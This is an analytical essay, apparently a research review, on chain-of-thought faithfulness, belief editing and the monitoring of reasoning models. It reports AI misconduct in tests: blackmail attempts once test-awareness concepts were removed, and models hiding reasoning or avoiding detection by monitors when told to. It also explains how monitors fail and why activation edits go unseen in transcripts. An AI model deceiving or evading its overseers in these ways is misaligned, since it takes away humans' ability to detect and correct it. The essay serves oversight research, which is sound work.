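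A concept can also be readable without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever they asked about it. When they replaced the "Spanish" concept with "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the readings, so information missing from the readings may still be present in the model.

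Removing concepts can disrupt much more than one belief. When the researchers deleted the ten strongest word directions at each position across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but accuracy on tasks such as judging sentiment barely fell. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, which supports the idea that written steps reduce how much the model has to keep in hidden states.

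A narrower intervention deleted the directions for about 30 words related to testing, such as "fake" and "fictional", while Sonnet 4.5 worked through a blackmail scenario. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This is good evidence that an unspoken belief can restrain behaviour. But the list also included general words such as "experiment", so the deletion may have removed more than the belief that the scenario was fake.

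### Planting a false request

Changing the text can leave an objection in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had previously rejected. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. But "BUT" ranked high in the J-lens readings just after the inserted choice, much more so than when they inserted the option it preferred. The text alone would suggest the edit had changed the model's preference.

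The November 2026 study *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* changed a model's hidden states rather than the text. The researcher first recorded the hidden states as the model prepared to write a haiku about one topic, such as quarks, and removed the part that wasn't specific to that topic. The researcher then asked the model for a haiku about a cellphone and added the quark vector at several layers as the model processed the end of the prompt. The researcher didn't intervene further while the model wrote.

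The model reasoned about quarks and wrote a haiku about them. When told to repeat the user's request word for word, it said the user had asked about a quark. Across six models and eight pairs of topics, the repeated request named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations. For the four models whose final haikus the researcher could score clearly, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

Text warnings hardly ever restored the true topic. Instead, the model sometimes wrote that the user had changed their mind or made a mistake. The researcher counted these explanations for only one model, where they appeared in 29% of the warned chains. The rest asserted the injected topic without explanation. The same kind of warning did correct a comparable false request when the researcher put it in the prompt as plain text.

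In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model attended to the true topic of the request two to three times as much after the injection as in a normal run. Blocking that attention didn't change the haiku it wrote after the injection, but in a normal run it made the model lose the topic entirely. The model could still use the direct route from prompt to answer, which often defeats a text edit, but that route no longer determined the output.

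The same method could make a model answer in French or write a sonnet instead of a haiku. A general challenge in the next message ("Are you sure that's what I asked?") didn't restore the requested output, but a correction that stated the real request did. These extra tests used one model and show a single run for each case.

The success depended on how the researcher made the vector. Ordinary steering, which adds a vector calculated by contrasting topics while the model writes, mostly made the model repeat itself by the time the vector was strong enough to change the subject. The successful vector came from the model's own internal state when given the other request. A prompt that produces the right state is easy to write for a haiku topic, but an editor who wants to insert a subtler belief first has to find a prompt that produces it. The six models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the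 effect was weak in a model without reasoning training, so it may not carry over to the largest models.

### Changing beliefs by training

Editing a model's text or activations doesn't change what its weights encode. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of giving a model a false belief: stating the claim in the prompt, making small calculated changes to particular weights (mechanistic editing), and training the model on invented documents that referred to the claim as a fact (synthetic document finetuning). The 24 claims ranged from obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to invented events from around the model's training cutoff.

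They measured what they call belief depth with three kinds of test. For the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, these work as follows:

- **Generality:** The model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. If it believes the claim, the estimate should reflect it.
- **Robustness:** The model criticises a text containing the claim, debates an opponent who rejects it, or gets more time to think.
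- **Internal representation:** A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classifies the model's hidden states for the claim.

Mechanistic editing mostly failed the first test, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee a usable belief. Prompted models did use the claim in their estimates but often gave it up when challenged, which resembles what Friedman and Duede call acceptance. A false line in a chain of thought is also text in the context, so it probably produces something closer to acceptance than to belief.

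Training on synthetic documents worked best. The trained models used the claims in related estimates and usually defended them. One model still recommended 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of thinking. But claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained brittle.

Ordinary probes tended to classify the false claims as true after either prompting or document training. The researchers then implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and trained a probe to distinguish them. It recognised most of the false facts it had not been trained on, and failed only on several of the most plausible invented events. Even when a model defends an implanted claim, its hidden states can therefore still differ from those for claims it learned normally.

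Training can also influence a model's unwritten reasoning without showing it examples of the desired behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" had become more prominent in its hidden states. Deleting the directions for these and related words raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on concepts the model never wrote down.

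*RELIEF* (2026) uses training to shape a model's beliefs about its own reasoning instead of its beliefs about the world. A model that has learned to describe itself as careful may reason exactly as before, so researchers have to test the depth of such a belief by observing how the model works through new problems.

### Text, activations and weights compared

Suppose an editor wants a model to treat 17 × 6 as 112 instead of 102. Writing "17 × 6 = 112" in the chain of thought states the claim exactly, but the model can check it against the question. The editor might be able to replace an unwritten 102 by changing a hidden state, if they can find where and how the model encodes that number. Training could make the model give 112 in later conversations too, but it would have to overcome what the model has already learned about multiplication.

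| | Text edit | Activation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reaches | Reasoning that depends on the written words | Unwritten concepts and intermediate results at the chosen layers and positions | Stored knowledge and habits, which then affect hidden states and text |
| Precision | Exact wording, uncertain effect | Depends on finding the right vector, place and strength; can disturb other concepts | Can target one fact, but the fact may not carry over to related questions |
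| How long it lasts | While the text stays in the context | While the intervention continues or the altered states remain stored | Across conversations, until further training changes it |
| How it can mislead | The model may argue for a claim its hidden states oppose, or ignore the claim and still seem to reason from it | The chain of thought may look sound and hide the change, or a strong push may force an answer | The model may repeat a claim it abandons when challenged, or defend one that its hidden states still mark as unusual |

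An activation edit is harder to find afterwards than an edit to text or weights. A text edit remains in a complete transcript, and altered weights can be compared with an earlier copy. In the haiku experiment, the user asked about a cellphone and the model wrote about a quark, but nothing in the transcript showed that anyone had intervened. Someone with access to the hidden states could have spotted "quark" with the logit lens, but would have had to know that it didn't belong there.

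## What can still be learned from reading or editing a chain of thought?

Anyone with a transcript can read a chain of thought, and anyone who runs the model can edit it. Neither task requires the tools for reading hidden states, which still make many mistakes. But the result of an edit is hard to interpret, because quite different processes inside a model can lead to the same response.

### What an edit can show

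Suppose a user asks whether to fly or take the train. The model writes that the train is cheaper and recommends it. An editor changes the line to "the train costs twice as much", and the model now recommends flying. This shows that a statement about price can change the recommendation, but not that price was the reason for the original one. If the user had mentioned a fear of flying, the model may have chosen the train while reading that and added the price afterwards.

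The editor can test the original line by deleting it without replacing it and, as Macar and colleagues did, deleting it again if it comes back. If the model still recommends the train, it didn't need the line, even though the opposite claim changed its answer. Cox and colleagues saw this difference in yes/no questions, where opposite arguments changed many more answers than an ellipsis did.

Deletion can mislead too. If the low price and the fear of flying are each enough for the model to recommend the train, removing only one won't change the recommendation, and an experimenter who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. The experimenter would have to remove both together to see their effect.

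| Result of the edit | What it supports | What it leaves open | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes to the one the edit implies | The model can use this text | Whether the original line contributed to the original answer | Delete the line without replacing it |
| The answer changes to something else | The edit disturbed the model | Whether any odd text would have done the same | Insert an equally odd line that has no bearing on the answer |
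| The model corrects the edit and keeps its answer | The model processed the altered line | Whether it redid the step or worked back from an answer it already had | Ask the question without written reasoning |
| The answer stays the same and the text never mentions the edit | Very little | Whether the line was decoration, the belief is in hidden states, or the model repaired the error silently | Measure the change in the answer's probability |
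| The later text follows the edit but the answer doesn't | Something other than the visible text can determine the answer | Whether that is the prompt or something stored along the way | Block the answer's attention to the prompt |

When editing a line leaves the answer unchanged, the next step depends on the reason. If the line had no effect on the answer, rewording it won't help. If the model's hidden states encode the belief, the editor has to change the prompt or the activations. If the model corrected the error that the edit introduced, also editing the supporting lines might work.

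### When the test changes what it measures

An edit can also make a model stop relying on text it would normally use. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at Brown University, reports evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers asked the model to add two three-digit numbers, such as 111 + 435. Its chain of thought adds the second number one digit at a time: 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

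For each step, researchers changed one digit in 256 chains of thought and recorded the next number the model produced. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the text should write 641. On average, the model produced the number implied by the edit in 39.3% of cases. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

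The researchers then let the model continue freely after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model explicitly corrected the error. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In another 10%, it added a step that made the error harmless, for example by subtracting 325 after an edit had made it add 500 instead of 100. In the remaining 13.3%, the chain led to a wrong sum but the model gave the right one. Kang and colleagues read the last two patterns as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. The corrections are harder to interpret, because the model might have detected the faulty addition or only a conflict with an answer it had computed without writing it down.

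To test whether the edit changed how the model worked, the researchers recorded its attention patterns in unedited runs on 20 other sums, then forced it to use those patterns on the edited chains. For the second addition, the model produced the number the edit implied in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. Forcing it to use patterns recorded from edited runs gave only 14.7%, so the forcing alone doesn't explain the increase. The model apparently detects a problem with the altered number and uses other information instead.

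A text edit can therefore make a model look less dependent on its chain of thought than it is in an ordinary run. But the 73.3% isn't the true rate of dependence, because the forced pattern prevents the model from checking the altered number as it normally might. The attention test covered one step of an easy task, and only a few other steps showed a similar, mostly weaker pattern. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on the reverse problem, in which changing a hidden state activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use and makes an unimportant state look important.

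Experimenters can avoid disturbing the model's normal process by comparing chains of thought that it wrote without interference. If it sometimes writes 541 and sometimes mistakenly writes 551, they can check whether its answers differ accordingly. However, whatever caused the mistake might also have caused the wrong answer.

### What a model has to write down

There is another reason to think that some written reasoning matters, and it doesn't depend on edits. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write some of its reasoning down if a task takes more dependent steps than it can do silently. Suppose a task takes n such steps and the model can do at most k between one readable token and the next. The calculation then has to pass through text at least

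⌈n / k⌉ − 1

times before the answer. With 1,000 steps and a k of 20, that is 49 times. The argument doesn't assume that the model is honest, since a model that wanted to hide its calculation would face the same limit.

This limit also helps interpret edits. A model can correct an altered result without writing out the correction only if it can recompute the result in k steps or fewer. A longer correction has to appear in the text. If a model still gets the right answer to a very long calculation after an edit, and neither the chain nor its tool calls contain a correction, the model probably had another copy of the result or the answer didn't depend on the altered line.

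OpenAI tested whether its model GPT-6 Astra could get around the limit. It gave Astra programming jobs, each paired with an unrelated mathematics problem, and told it to hide its work on the mathematics. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could read everything it wrote noticed the extra mathematics every time. This is good evidence that Astra's long calculations still leave readable traces. However, the test was fairly easy for the monitor, because it was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and mathematics stands out in a programming job.

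The argument leaves out much of what a reader might want to know. A model may not need to write any steps to act on a motive. If it favours its developer's products, it could apply that preference within a single forward pass and then write a long, accurate comparison of the alternatives. It has to write down the comparison but not the preference, so correcting an error in the comparison might leave the recommendation unchanged. Dhoot and colleagues' results with hints fit this, since models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it but usually wrote out the working for a complex one.

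The steps a harmful plan requires can also look harmless. An embezzler has to add up the same columns as an honest bookkeeper, and a reader who sees only the sums can't tell the two apart. An AI agent can also keep intermediate results outside its chain of thought, in program code or in messages to tools, so a monitor has to read those too.

Models often write down more than they need to, either because they imitate human writing or because training encouraged it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to reason in text, as opposed to a necessity. Much of what a chain of thought reveals about a model's motives is there because of this propensity, which the model could lose without getting worse at any task.

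### How readable Astra's reasoning is

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another, and AISI notes that the monitor reviews both the other model's actions and its reasoning text. To measure how well this works, OpenAI gives one model a task and asks a second model a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a programming problem. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

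Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter chains. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed among longer chains, and in several tests it largely closed.

In two tests, Astra remained harder to read than Sol even when their chains of thought were equally long. One test involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. The added opinions shifted the spread of Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of them. The necessity argument doesn't cover this kind of influence, because a model can follow an opinion without any calculation. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's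 did, so a reader could learn something from the answer that was missing from the reasoning.

Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought. OpenAI calls this ability controllability, and measures it by giving models ordinary benchmark questions along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters or to avoid certain words. Long chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In AISI's test, Astra followed instructions on 93% of samples and Sol on 48%. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described low controllability as a reassuring limitation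 of the leading models.

In one example, OpenAI asked the model Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra described a desk, a mug and dust in the sunlight, then answered correctly. Editing a detail of that description, such as the mug's colour, would presumably not have changed the answer. But the question needed only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning it depends on.

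Controllability measures whether a model can shape its reasoning on request, not whether it does so unprompted. When OpenAI asked the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), relays OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does better still in some tests.

Lower monitorability also makes favourable findings about a model's behaviour harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaved better or that the monitor missed more. OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, and its tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. The doubt is therefore greater for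 subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor research, which is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake without seeing the reasoning.

### The dispute over the cause

If Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, later models will probably be even harder to monitor. If a training or design choice was responsible, OpenAI might be able to reverse it.

OpenAI attributes the rise in controllability mainly to greater capability. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise Astra's chains of thought to any significant degree, and quite confident that changes to the architecture do not explain the rise. Across several generations, models that could do more without written reasoning were also better at controlling their written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and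 other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.

OpenAI's evidence also points to training. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Its November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both raise controllability. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI researchers deny that architecture caused the wider fall in Astra's monitorability. But the November study linked some architectural changes to better silent reasoning, so Astra's design could still have contributed slightly by reducing how much the model needs to write.

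Mowshowitz doubts that capability is the whole explanation. He argues that Astra's monitorability fell much further than earlier trends would suggest, mostly in tests where honest reasoning could count against the model. He suspects that Astra's looped design, indirect pressure on its reasoning during training, and training data describing how AI companies monitor chains of thought contributed. The pattern is some evidence for his view, but the same tests also tend to involve choices that need little calculation, so a model that writes only what it needs would show much the same losses. He adds that OpenAI's explanation would be more worrying if it were right, because it leaves no mistake to fix.

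Redwood Research's doubts concern both design and training. Its researchers think Astra may be much deeper than OpenAI's previous models, so its architecture could matter. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an earlier incident in which OpenAI graded some models' chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, and the reviewer found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The incident isn't direct evidence about Astra, but it shows that pressure on the chain of thought can enter training unnoticed.

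Better data could narrow the dispute. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to how much its finished models can do without written reasoning. If Astra fell on the same curve as earlier models, ordinary progress would be enough to explain what it can do without written reasoning. If it did much better than the curve predicts, architecture or some other change would be a likelier cause. Explaining its controllability would require a separate comparison of the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

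### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers could try to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's reasoning may be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so a developer could use more computation to have models write more. Simply asking a model to be easier to monitor may not be enough, since Astra did not become so when OpenAI asked.

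Training might work better. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Informative here means having high mutual information, which can be written as

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C),

where X is the prompt, C the chain, Y the output and H the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that a reader who has seen only the prompt considers two answers equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought makes one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain has supplied 0.53 bits.

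The method improved monitorability in all three models tested. Each model's reasoning had become less monitorable before the method was applied, for instance because training had compressed it or taught the model to get past a monitor. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

However, a chain of thought can be informative without causing the answer. If a model has already chosen an answer and then writes an argument for it, the argument predicts that answer very well. The training could therefore help someone who reads the chain more than someone who edits it. But Bakker and Anwar report that the training made the chain more relevant to the final answer in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, which is encouraging for editors too.

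In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues for the same priority on legal and political grounds, saying that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that more capable systems must remain open to scrutiny. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but its system card for Astra doesn't specify the limit.

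### Relying on hidden states instead

Others would put more effort into reading hidden states. Even if developers protect the chain of thought, better models will need it less, so a safety strategy that depends on it may not last. OpenAI concludes from Astra that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. It is considering activation monitoring and training models to confess to misbehaviour.

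This is a good reason to develop such methods, but not to give up readable text now. The output of natural language autoencoders, for example, still contains many made-up details. Researchers can also check the new methods against written reasoning. If a probe detects a plan that the model later writes down, that is some evidence that the probe works. Without the text, it would be harder to tell whether a method had found something real or made an error.

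### The case for accepting neuralese

A more radical position is that neuralese might make models better aligned, even though people couldn't read it. The argument starts with tasks that have no exact test of success, such as giving advice or writing a joke. For these tasks, developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate the first model's answers, then reward the first model for high predicted ratings. The first model can learn to exploit mistakes in those predictions instead of giving better answers.

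Training directly on examples of good answers would avoid the need for a grader that the model could fool. This is awkward to combine with written reasoning because the model chooses each token from a list, and gradients can't pass through that choice to earlier steps. Gradients can pass through hidden vectors, so a developer could train hidden reasoning to lead to good answers. They would show the model a good answer, measure how improbable it was under the model, and pass gradients back through every step of the reasoning.

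This identifies a real weakness of current training, but neuralese isn't necessary to fix it. A developer can sample written chains of thought and reward each one according to how probable it makes the good answer. For a prompt x, a good answer y and a sampled chain c, the gradient is the average over chains of

log p(y | x, c) · ∇ log p(c | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, c).

The first term favours chains that made the good answer more probable than other chains did, and the second improves the model's answer given the chain. Neither term contains a learned grader. Training through hidden vectors may take much less compute, because the developer wouldn't need to sample so many chains, but that wouldn't show that neuralese improves alignment. Its supporters would need evidence that a model trained through vectors behaves better on new tasks than one trained on the same examples through text.

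The method also has limits. A request for a short story has many good answers, and the example in the training data is only one. Training gives a model no credit for developing a different good idea, so it does little to teach the model to choose one idea and refine it. Gradients can also shrink or grow out of control over a long series of steps. AI agents that learn by acting in the world would still need rewards for their actions.

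Good answers in training don't show what process produced them. Two models could give the same answers to every training example, one because it is trying to help and the other because it has learned what its developers want to see. Reading their chains of thought, or editing them and observing what the models do next, might reveal the difference. If the models reasoned in hidden vectors, known as neuralese, researchers would have to find the difference in vectors that training had shaped only for the model's own use.
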